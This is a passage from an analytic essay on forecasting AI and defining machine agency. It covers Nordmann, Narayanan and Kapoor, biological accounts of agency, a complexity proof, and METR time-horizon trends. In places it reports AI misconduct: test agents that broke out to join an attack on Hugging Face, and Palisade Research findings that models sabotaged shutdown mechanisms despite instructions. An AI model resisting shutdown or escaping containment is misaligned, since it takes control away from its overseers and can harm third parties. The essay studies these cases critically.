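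The passage still claims more than ignorance can support. "Could well turn out to be false" is a statement about probability, and the passage's only support for it is the lack of proof on the other side. The passage also moves from thousands of years to fifty without explanation. A person can deny that AI is thousands of years away and still expect it in 2300. If we knew only that human-level AI would arrive within the next thousand years, with every date equally likely, the chance of its arriving in the first fifty years would be 5%. That might justify some thought, but few people would say that something with a 5% chance "could well" happen.

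Bostrom's sentence is much easier to defend in 2026, because its defenders can point to working systems and measured progress that did not exist when he wrote it. This is the kind of support Nordmann was asking for.

### Judging a promise from where we stand

Nordmann wants ethicists to ask a different question about new technology, not to ignore it. He reasons that our values, laws and problems come from a particular history and could have been different, but they are still the only ones we have to judge with.

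Ethicists usually ask what the future of technology will bring and then try to evaluate the answer. Nordmann thinks this leaves them without a usable standard. It is doubtful that there is a fixed human nature to measure the future against, and the forecast usually implies that today's values will no longer apply. If ethicists decide for future people what will be good for them, they are being paternalistic, but if they leave everything to future people, they have given up on ethics.

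Nordmann would rather ask why we should accept this promised future now. People can answer that from their present circumstances, because such promises affect their money, their laws and sometimes their bodies. They can ask how credible the promise is, whether it would solve a problem they recognise, and what they would have to change. The question also reminds them that they have a choice. Nordmann quotes a *Guardian* headline that describes human re-engineering as a race with no "stop-button", and objects that new technology depends on what societies invest in and adopt.

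For machine agents, this means asking less about what life among them would be like and more about the people building them. One such question is why a company should be free to run more than a thousand agents that may be able to reach other people's computers.

This is a good question, but answering it still requires forecasting, because nobody can judge how credible a promise is without estimating what the research will produce. The question also assumes that the public can accept or refuse the technology. That assumption was more realistic for the government research programmes Nordmann often had in mind than for private companies, which can build agents without most people's approval. People who have no say in a technology may need forecasts even more, because all they can do is prepare.

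### Roache's reply and the 2009 restatement

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in the same journal in 2008, calling the issue of speculation a red herring. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever matters most, which depends only partly on how likely it is. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can recommend preparing for a very unlikely event if it would be bad enough. She also argued that a rule against speculation would exclude some of the most important projects in ethics and leave scientific progress without ethical guidance.

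Her point about guidance is strongest when a technology is young. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the difficulty in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to change, people do not yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. Nordmann partly answers this. He thinks ethicists can examine funding decisions, promises and the assumptions behind current research before any product exists. But an ethicist who asks whether a research programme is worth funding will soon have to ask what happens if it succeeds.

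Roache's point about priorities requires at least a rough probability for both the unlikely disaster and the likely nuisance being compared, but Nordmann complains that speculators either give none or quietly treat the event as certain. Cost-benefit analysis cannot justify preparing for a disaster if nobody can say whether its probability is one in ten or one in ten billion. Roache has a good reply to people who dismiss a scenario merely because it is improbable, but less to offer against those who object that nobody has estimated its probability.

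The dispute has continued in bioethics. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that judging the whole field by the same standards of practical impact may wrongly restrict speculative work.

In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), Nordmann and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy, restated the case against speculation in more practical terms. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto had warned that ethics was lagging behind nanoscience. Six years later the ethics of nanoscience had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. Nordmann and Rip thought too much of this work was about the distant future.

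They were answering the argument that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. They wrote that this overlooks the fact that an ethicist who works on one problem is not working on another. They gave the example of remote patient monitoring, which was likely to transform relations between patients, doctors and hospitals but had attracted little attention. They also feared that worries about the most futuristic visions would make people suspicious of all research in the field.

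Nordmann and Rip asked for less speculation, not an end to it, and for more discussion of the "quality of promises". They noted that hardly any institution had a reason to check predictions about nanotechnology or to hold people to account for them. AI has more such institutions today, including METR and government institutes that test models. Their results sometimes contradict what enthusiasts or sceptics expected.

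### What academic papers on AI catastrophe assume

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) draws on Nordmann in a review of academic papers about AI escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. The researchers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of scholarly work, on 27 September 2024 and found 233 items. They removed 45 duplicates, screened the remaining 188 by abstract, and kept 110 to read closely. They then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

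They found that many papers define AI by comparing it with human beings. Many also bring in consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tend to assume, without showing how, that machines will acquire them. Authors often switch from AI to AGI partway through and seldom define AGI clearly. They also often give specific dates or probabilities. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another speculates that language agents could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, investment, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few exceptions, argues that resource constraints and the laws of physics will limit growth in AI.

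The finding about chips and money is the most damaging because it shows forecasters making the mistake about possibility that Nordmann criticizes. A forecast that leaves out what a machine would cost and who would pay for it is at best a claim about what could exist in principle.

Bareis and colleagues admit that the two databases are incomplete and that critics of these scenarios seem to publish elsewhere. Technical AI safety researchers often do too, in preprints and on company websites. The search terms included "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which favoured papers with dramatic language. The search would have missed a sober study of how agents evade monitoring unless the study used such terms. The reviewers also tend to write "many" or "almost no" where a count would be more useful, and they searched well before the agents of 2026 appeared.

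The reviewers go further than their evidence when they conclude that these futures are better described as speculative "wishful worries" than as plausible outcomes that policymakers should prioritise. A bad argument for a claim leaves it unsupported but does not make it implausible. The reviewers also say that nobody can prove or disprove these scenarios, so their review can show at most that the papers it covers give policymakers little reason to believe them.

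### Whether speculation uses up attention

Bareis and colleagues repeat the claim that attention is limited, so effort spent on one future is lost to other problems, but they do not test it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then asked them how concerned they were about various risks.

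Headlines about catastrophe increased participants' concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about those harms than about existential risk.

The experiments are good evidence that worrying about one problem does not simply make the public worry less about another. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since the participants only read some headlines. The experiments also measured concern, and people can be concerned about a problem without giving it any time or money.

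Nordmann was thinking mainly of ethicists, whose working time is limited. An ethics committee that spends an afternoon on machines that read thoughts cannot spend it on patient monitoring. But the number of ethicists is not fixed. The growth that Nordmann and Rip described suggests that grand visions can attract people and money to a field, and some of the newcomers may work on ordinary problems. Showing that speculation squandered attention would require an estimate of how much work on current problems there would have been without it. Neither Nordmann's papers nor the 2026 review contains one.

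### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a related view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) and restate it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They argue that a long causal chain connects gains in AI capability to effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They compare AI to electricity, and they do not think that it is weak or that its progress will stop.

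Narayanan and Kapoor divide the chain into four stages. Narayanan illustrates them with programming in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay. Developers create a capability, such as a language model, and then turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters learn to make simple apps with it. Finally, people and institutions adapt, and software might become extremely personalised. Each stage has its own speed limits, and the last can be very slow. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. They also report that almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

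Much of this resembles Nordmann's position. Narayanan and Kapoor want researchers to get better at measuring the present before putting more effort into prediction, and they have argued separately that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 when asked. However, they do forecast that AI will spread slowly, because earlier technologies did. They also expect the obstacles to hold even if AI systems learn to improve their own design, which no measurement of present AI could establish.

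Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they predict slow effects on society, not slow gains in capability. That is consistent, but like the Erewhonian writer who excuses every defect in a machine as a sign of its youth, they need to name observations that would count against them, and they name a few. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which systems design better versions of themselves.

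The September guide changed the presentation more than the thesis. Some readers had taken "normal" to mean mundane or predictable, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had conveyed the contrast with talk of superintelligence. They stressed that social effects are hard to foresee. Few people expected chatbots to contribute to delusions, and the widespread election manipulation that many predicted had not occurred.

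Critics have challenged both the word "normal" and the predictions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the essay allows for systems that sound close to AGI, which would not be normal. That objection is mostly about the title. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, raised a more serious one. He argued that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability includes tools and training, and that a good team with simple software can get nearly all the accuracy available. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. The persuasion prediction is only about getting people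 to act against their own interests, which a machine that wins arguments has not necessarily done.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since turned to agents. Their *At a glance* lists an essay from June 2026 called *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* and one from August called *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The "can't yet" in the second title can be checked now, whereas the "won't" in the first is a prediction. The August essay discusses two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues reported in July in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering for research questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are enough to show that the agents had a serious weakness, but they provide little evidence about how long it will last.

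Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on a paper about reliability. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they suggest that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. Two agents might each complete 80% of their tasks but differ in reliability. If one always fails at the same kind of task, its owner can give those tasks to a person, but if the other fails at random, somebody has to check everything it does.

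### What the agents of 2026 do to Nordmann's example

In 2007 greater machine agency was a guess about the future. By the minimal definition, people can now observe it, since agents complete research tasks on their own and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had ordered. Nordmann wrote that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that it underwrites research somebody is already funding. Companies are paying to develop machine agents, so he would not have to change his method to take the subject seriously.

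The existence of these agents adds no support to the second half of his example, that the law should hold machines responsible. Serious crimes usually require intent or recklessness, and punishment is meant to affect whoever receives it. An agent that picks its own steps towards a goal set by a test may meet neither condition. The argument now relies on an ambiguity in the word "agent", because the "if" clause is true of agents in the minimal sense, while the "then" clause needs agents in a much stronger sense.

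The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks OpenAI was careless. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that the company took a common kind of agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran large numbers of them behind poor barriers, which he compares to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway. If he is right, a legal case would need only a human defendant. Newport also blames the company's haste on its belief in superintelligence. That would be an example of what Nordmann warned about, an imagined future affecting what people do in the present, although Newport relies partly on unnamed sources for the motive.

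The attack is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the risks of AI arise when companies deploy it and not when they develop it, because these agents did their damage during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that controlling AI without first giving it the right values does not seem particularly hard. They could reply that agents able to reach another company's systems are effectively deployed, and that ordinary precautions would have stopped them. Both replies may be right, but OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its agents and failed. Even if control is technically easy, it does little good if companies in a hurry neglect it.

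It is less clear whether Nordmann's advice would have served people well in 2007. A criminal code for machines drafted that year would be of little use today. Research on containing a program that looks for ways out of its test would have been much more useful, though it was just as speculative at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a similar pattern in the forecasts that Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author of *AI 2027*, made in 2021. The forecasts were strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. Two examples cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that speculating about what machines will do can be more useful than speculating about the laws and customs they will require.

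Nordmann's demand for evidence still applies to anyone who argues from the Hugging Face attack to human extinction, since that argument has many steps and the attack supports only the early ones. It also applies to Newport, who says that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine and that, if one is possible at all, we are "many, many key technical innovations away". One of his readers replied that the best models scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-3 early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September, which overstates the result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on the standard set-up it uses to compare models, and 99.9% only on a set-up with features that OpenAI had designed. Even 62.7% is a very large gain in a few months. Newport's claim is also a forecast, and it would be easier to assess if he listed the missing innovations, so that people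 could check whether anyone is producing them.

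## The view that the answer depends on what agency is

A list of missing innovations would help only if people agreed on what a machine needs to be an agent. Some philosophers and biologists think the argument about machine agency goes wrong because people haven't agreed on this. In their view, neither what machines do now nor how fast they are improving can settle the matter until someone has said what agency requires.

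How we define agency affects what counts as evidence of progress towards it. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A rising time horizon is progress towards agency if being an agent means completing long tasks unaided, but if it means having goals of one's own, a system might do ten years of a person's work and be no closer to agency.

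People define agency differently partly because they start from different examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory starts from intentional action, which it explains as behaviour caused by the agent's mental states and events, but some beings incapable of intentional action seem to be genuine agents too. In *Agency* (2026), the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie argues that taking human intentional action as the model makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. A machine seems to need beliefs and intentions to meet a definition modelled on people, while a definition modelled on bacteria requires neither but may require something that computers lack.

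### Three conditions drawn from living things

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde take simple living things as their model of an agent. They were unhappy with the definitions used in AI and robotics. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, for example, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. That definition seems to include thermostats, and it relies on the words "perceiving" and "acting", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. Barandiaran and colleagues instead propose three conditions that an agent must meet.

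On one account of agency, one condition is individuality, which means that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A cell, by contrast, continually produces its own membrane and the molecules it consists of, so its boundary does not depend on anyone's interests. If an observer always had to draw the boundary, a second observer would have to draw one around the first, and so on without end.

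Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is harder to pin down than it looks. An agent need not supply the energy, because a gliding bird supplies very little and gliding is still something it does. Statistical measures of influence do not work well either, since a person diving off a cliff moves in much the same way as a person falling off it. Barandiaran and colleagues say instead that an agent changes the terms of the interaction. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the conditions that constrain how they affect each other. Then

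d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*).

These two equations have the same form, so nothing in them singles out the agent. A third equation does:

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* belongs to *Q*.

Over some period *T*, the system's own state determines a change in some of the conditions. For example, a diver uses her muscles to leave the ground, and gravity causes the rest of her motion.

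The remaining condition is normativity, which means that an agent's activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the agent itself. A bacterium's search for food meets this condition because the bacterium can fail and will die if it keeps failing, regardless of how an observer judges it. A planet's motion does not meet it, because a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they serve none of the person's aims, so they are not actions.

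A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. A kitten being warmed by its mother does not, because the warmth serves the kitten's needs but the mother provides it.

On this account, an agent is a self-maintaining organisation that regulates its interactions with its environment in ways that help sustain it. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that only optimise a function somebody else has fixed, but they don't exclude all machines. They write that being alive is enough for agency but may not be necessary, because habits or patterns of brain activity might also sustain themselves, and they see an opening for robotics there. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still begins with self-maintaining protocells, simple forerunners of living cells, and traces agency from them up to human autonomy.

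The weakest part of the definition is interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to describe a change as a new condition on the interaction or as another variable within it. If so, the definition depends on an observer, which they wanted to avoid.

### Jaeger's argument about algorithms

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Johannes Jaeger (2023) draws a much stronger conclusion from the same biological tradition. He argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and that making them more capable will not change that.

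Jaeger holds that general intelligence includes setting one's own goals, and he thinks organisms can do this because they manufacture themselves. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins work only if they fold correctly, which requires a regulated interior. The membrane and its transport proteins regulate that interior, and they are themselves made of fats and folded proteins. Each part of the process depends on the others, and nobody told the cell to keep it going. An algorithm gets its instructions, data and objective from people, even when the objective is as general as completing phrases in a language, so it always acts on someone else's behalf. Adding parameters or data does not change this, because in Jaeger's view agency depends on organisation, not size.

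Jaeger adds two differences. First, engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many different programs, whereas in a cell the genome codes for the enzymes that read it. Putting the program in a robot does not remove this difference, because people still have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the program. Second, algorithms operate in what Jaeger, following the statistician Leonard Savage, calls a small world, where every problem is well defined, whereas organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they must work out what is relevant before they can solve anything.

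Jaeger leaves open the possibility that someone could make an artificial agent. He grants that programs can imitate self-production, and mentions examples going back to the mathematician John von Neumann, but he argues that such a simulation would always leave something out. He thinks a real artificial agent would need new materials and a new kind of computer, and he expects that if AGI ever comes, it will come from a biological laboratory.

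An obvious objection to Jaeger's emphasis on where goals come from is that no organism chose its drive to survive, and many human ambitions come from parents and teachers. A doctor whose parents pushed her into medicine is still an agent when she treats a patient. Jaeger's claim that organisms have something at stake is stronger. A cell dies if it stops maintaining itself, while people can store a program, erase it and reload it without affecting its performance. But Jaeger mostly assumes that a thing must be able to die before it can want anything.

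He also makes testable claims about performance. He writes that algorithms cannot compete with people at tasks that call for common sense or involve ill-defined problems, and that a purely syntactic system has no double meanings. The record since then is mixed. In METR's recent tests, models did badly at work that calls for judgement, roughly as he would expect, but language models now explain puns quite well. He could call that mimicry, but if success at a task is only mimicry, failure at it is not evidence that a model lacks agency.

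### Accounts that existing machines may satisfy

The philosopher Daniel Dennett required much less of an agent. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he described predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and expecting it to do what would be rational given them. Someone playing chess against a computer should assume that it wants to win and will find the good moves, because working out its moves from the circuits would take far too long. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires. He was willing to include thermostats, though a thermostat is so simple that the method has almost no advantage over describing its parts.

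The philosopher Ned Block raised the standard objection to views of this kind in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table of sensible conversations. It would behave just like an intelligent speaker, but it seems to have no intelligence. Nobody could build a table that large, so the example is a stronger objection to defining mind by behaviour than to using behaviour as evidence about real machines.

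Patrick Butlin looks at how a system came to behave as it does. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), he argues that a system meets plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency if it learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more reward. If it also uses a model of its environment to predict the results of possible actions, he thinks it can act for reasons in a sense worth taking seriously.

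Butlin and Barandiaran and colleagues therefore disagree about systems that learn to pursue a reward, which usually comes from a function that engineers wrote. Butlin counts such a system as a minimal agent, but Barandiaran and colleagues deny that it is one if it does nothing else, because somebody else set its standard of success. They can agree about everything the system does, so no test of skill could show which of them is right.

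In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Leonard Dung rates systems on goal-directedness, autonomy, direct influence on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer about whether they are agents. A system can score high on one quality and low on another. These ratings make it easy to compare a chess program with a research assistant, but they do not show which qualities a machine needs, or how much of each, before anyone should hold it responsible for something.

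### One software project

Suppose a firm asks an AI system to move its billing records to a new database within a week. The system is a language model working in a loop with software tools. It makes a plan, rewrites the code, drops one approach when the tests fail, and finishes on time without help. The firm chose the goal and pays for the computers. The system is an agent by the minimal definition, but the other accounts give different results.

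| Condition | Does the billing system meet it? | Could more capability repair the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | No. Developers decide what counts as one system. | No |
| Interactional asymmetry | Loosely, because it changes the conditions it works under. Strictly no, because it is not an individual. | No |
| Normativity | No. The firm sets the standard of success. | No |
| Self-manufacture and embodiment | No | No |
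| Coping with a large world | Partly, judging by behaviour | Yes, judging by behaviour |
| Predictability from goals | Mostly | Yes |
| Learning from reward | Yes, if its training included reinforcement learning | No failure to repair |
| Looking ahead with a model of the environment | Probably, judging by its plans | Yes |
| Planning, autonomy and the other graded qualities | To a fairly high degree | Mostly |

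A system that finished the job in an hour would fail the biological conditions in the same way, so trends in capability are the wrong evidence on the demanding accounts.

A change in a system's circumstances might bring it closer to agency than a gain in skill would. Suppose the system sold its services and used the income to rent the computers it runs on. Its income and its continued operation would then depend on each other. It could also fail by going broke, which does not depend on a customer's opinion. This arrangement is close to the mutual dependence that Barandiaran and colleagues describe, although the computers, unlike most parts of a cell, would survive without the whole. Jaeger would not accept this case, because people would still make the hardware. But anyone who takes the three conditions seriously has reason to watch how companies set up and pay for their systems. A fairly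 simple trading program could be put in the same position, so a much less capable system might come closer to agency in this sense.

Autonomy, one of Dung's graded qualities, also depends partly on circumstances. The firm could increase the system's autonomy without improving the model, by no longer requiring a person to approve each change.

### A proof about learning to behave like people

Some sceptics say that capability itself has a ceiling. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. Roughly, the work required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing would be enough.

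They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>s</sub>| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>s</sub> contains those suitable in *s*. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as the situations become more complex, but not too fast. This is a very low standard. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeded 2% of the time would satisfy a margin of one percentage point. Dr Ingenia's method also does not have to find such a program every time.

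The proof links this task to a problem that mathematicians already knew to be hard. The problem is to decide, from examples labelled 0 or 1, whether a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, given that one of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, though nobody has proved this. An efficient learner that worked on any set of examples would solve the problem, because one could check whether the program it produces beats a coin toss. So if the problem has no efficient solution, no such learner exists.

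Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw in the proof is in the words "any set of examples". Van Rooij and colleagues describe a learner of human behaviour, but the proof requires a learner that can handle every distribution of examples a computer can efficiently generate. Human behaviour is only one such distribution, and it is highly structured. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

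Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to other tasks. If it worked for human behaviour, it would also show that no machine could learn to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is an easy task. The proof does show that no efficient method can learn everything, but it leaves open whether one can learn human behaviour.

A report of a talk by van Rooij stated the claim more carefully, as a theorem that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models" (Neerlandistiek, 2024). Practical machine learning depends on such assumptions. Engineers make them when they choose designs that suit the data, such as the networks that made image recognition work.

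Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results no learner could predict. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, since their working memory is small. If they use pen and paper, the written steps might appear among the learner's examples and make learning easier. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is efficiently learnable.

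Even a repaired proof would have limited bearing on agency, because it would concern learning to behave like a human being. A bacterium meets Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency without behaving like one, and the billing system does not need to behave like one to move the records.

### Being an agent and having an agent's effects

Near the end of his argument, Jaeger conflates whether a machine is an agent in the full sense with whether it could do what an agent could do. Having argued that algorithms lack agency, he concludes that they will depend on people to mediate their effects on the world for the foreseeable future, and that AGI "running free" outside its computing environment is extremely unlikely.

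This does not follow. Jaeger himself says a program can affect the world by influencing its user or through the hardware it runs on. People have to provide the connections, but they do not have to approve each use of them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did not need to make their own hardware, because people had already built the computers and networks.

A system's behaviour has real effects even if it is only mimicry. A simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet, but a program that imitates a bookkeeper adding up a column has still added up the column. Writing software is like adding in this respect. If the billing system only mimics a programmer, the firm's records are still in the new database at the end of the week, and a system that only mimicked an intruder would still have put its code in somebody else's network.

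Programs can have large effects without being agents even in the minimal sense. In August 2012, after a faulty update, trading software at Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $400 million. The software followed a fixed routine, so turning it off was enough to end the damage. A system that could adjust by looking for another route when somebody blocked it would be harder to stop. This ability to adjust is part of the minimal definition of agency, and a system can have it without maintaining itself.

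Many disputes about the future therefore do not depend on full agency. Whether and how soon AI systems will replace programmers, break into computers or escape containment depends on their skill, their access and the precautions people take.

Full agency matters more in disputes about what we would owe machines and what we could blame them for, as in Nordmann's example of criminal codes for machines. If a system only carries out other people's purposes, it is hard to see how switching it off could frustrate any purpose of its own, though the system might still matter morally if it could suffer. Full agency also bears on the Erewhonian author's fear that machines would supplant humanity. If full agency requires a life of one's own, machines could destroy humanity without being its successors in any sense he would have recognised.

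The question of whether machines would resist being switched off belongs partly to each group. Jaeger argues that they have no drive to preserve themselves, and he may be right. But Stuart Russell, the textbook's co-author, points out that a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone turns it off, so an ordinary task can give it a reason to stay on. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models simple problems to solve and told them that a shutdown was coming. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish, even when instructed not to interfere with it, and in some set-ups they did so in up to 97% of runs. The researchers did not need to assume that the models valued their own survival. A system that resists only to finish a task should stop resisting when the task is done, whereas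 an organism works to keep itself alive until it dies.

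## The view that trends are the right evidence, and how past forecasts fared

Many disputes about future machines depend on skill, which people can measure repeatedly as it changes. Forecasters who use trends treat what machines can do now as the latest point in a series. They agree with Butler that we can learn little from the present level by itself, and with Nordmann that a forecast needs evidence from the present. Suppose the best AI system can complete tasks that take a person five hours, while the best system nine months earlier could complete only one-hour tasks. Five hours is still short compared with a month-long project, but the increase is a reason to expect more.

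The Erewhonian author also relied on the pace of change, but he had no measurements, so nobody could check his prediction. A forecaster with a measured trend can name a date, and others can later see whether it was wrong.

### What an extrapolation assumes

Extrapolation means extending a measured trend beyond the observed data. The forecaster has to assume that the measure will keep tracking what people care about. A chess rating, for example, measures skill at chess well but general intelligence poorly.

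The forecaster also has to choose a curve. Suppose a quantity rises from 1 to 2 in a year. A straight line and an exponential curve both fit these two observations perfectly. After ten years, the straight line, which adds 1 every year, gives 11, while the exponential curve, which doubles every year, gives 1,024.

A trend also depends on the window, meaning how far back the data go. A long window contains more data, but the older data may come from conditions that no longer hold. In a short window, one or two unusual machines can change the slope a lot.

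Finally, the forecaster assumes that whatever caused the trend will go on causing it. A ten-year-old who has been growing six centimetres a year would be more than three metres tall at forty if the trend continued. People know that children stop growing, but they know much less about what drives progress in AI and when it might stop.

The usual model for exponential forecasts is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nordmann objects that popular graphs extend this law from the computer industry to all technology, and adds that it held there partly because computer companies used it as a roadmap.

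### The brain-interface forecast

Nordmann's best example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. These devices let completely paralysed people spell out words on a screen by concentrating. They transmitted 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, communication might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 at a similar rate of progress. Nordmann complained that the minutes contained neither a claim that the trend would hold nor a challenge to it.

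People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or about 750 letters, which is 150 times the speed of 2006. The devices had become 20 times faster in four years. If they had kept improving at that rate, they would have needed

4 × ln 150 / ln 20 ≈ 6.7 years

to match speech, and would have done so around 2013. If they had instead gained the same amount every year, about 1.2 letters a minute, they would have needed more than 600 years. The workshop's date of 2020 fits neither curve. It implies a doubling about every two years, whereas the speed had been doubling every eleven months. Two years is the pace of Moore's law, so Nordmann may have been right to suspect that the minutes silently relied on it.

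By 2020 researchers at Stanford University had a system that decoded a paralysed man's brain activity as he tried to write by hand, producing about 90 characters a minute. In 2023 the Stanford group decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, and a San Francisco team reached 78 words a minute with a woman who had had a stroke. Both systems got about 25% of words wrong. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, cut the error rate to about 3% for a man with motor neurone disease, but he conversed at only about 32 words a minute.

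The devices of 2020 had about an eighth of the speed that the workshop had suggested, and the fastest device in 2023 had about half the speed of speech. The straight line also did badly, giving 22 letters a minute for 2020 and 25 for 2023. The exponential curve gives about 180,000 letters a minute for 2020, far faster than anyone can read. Real speeds doubled very roughly every three years after 2006, a rate nobody could have worked out from two readings.

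The measure also became harder to interpret. A system that produces 78 words a minute and gets a quarter of them wrong is not clearly better than one that produces 32 and gets nearly all of them right.

In a footnote, Nordmann gave a special reason to doubt this forecast. He argued that a thought has a meaning, and that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts. Later devices support him on this point, because they decode attempts to move a hand or a mouth. But the forecast in the minutes was about the speed of communication. That speed rose a great deal without anyone learning to read thoughts, so anyone who expected slow devices because of Nordmann's footnote would have been wrong.

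### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are a much better series, because they cover many models and METR explains how it gets them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes an average of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

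*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>).

Here *P*(*t*) is the agent's chance of completing a task of length *t*, and β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, since *P*(*t*) is one half when *t* equals *h*. The horizon for 80% success is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

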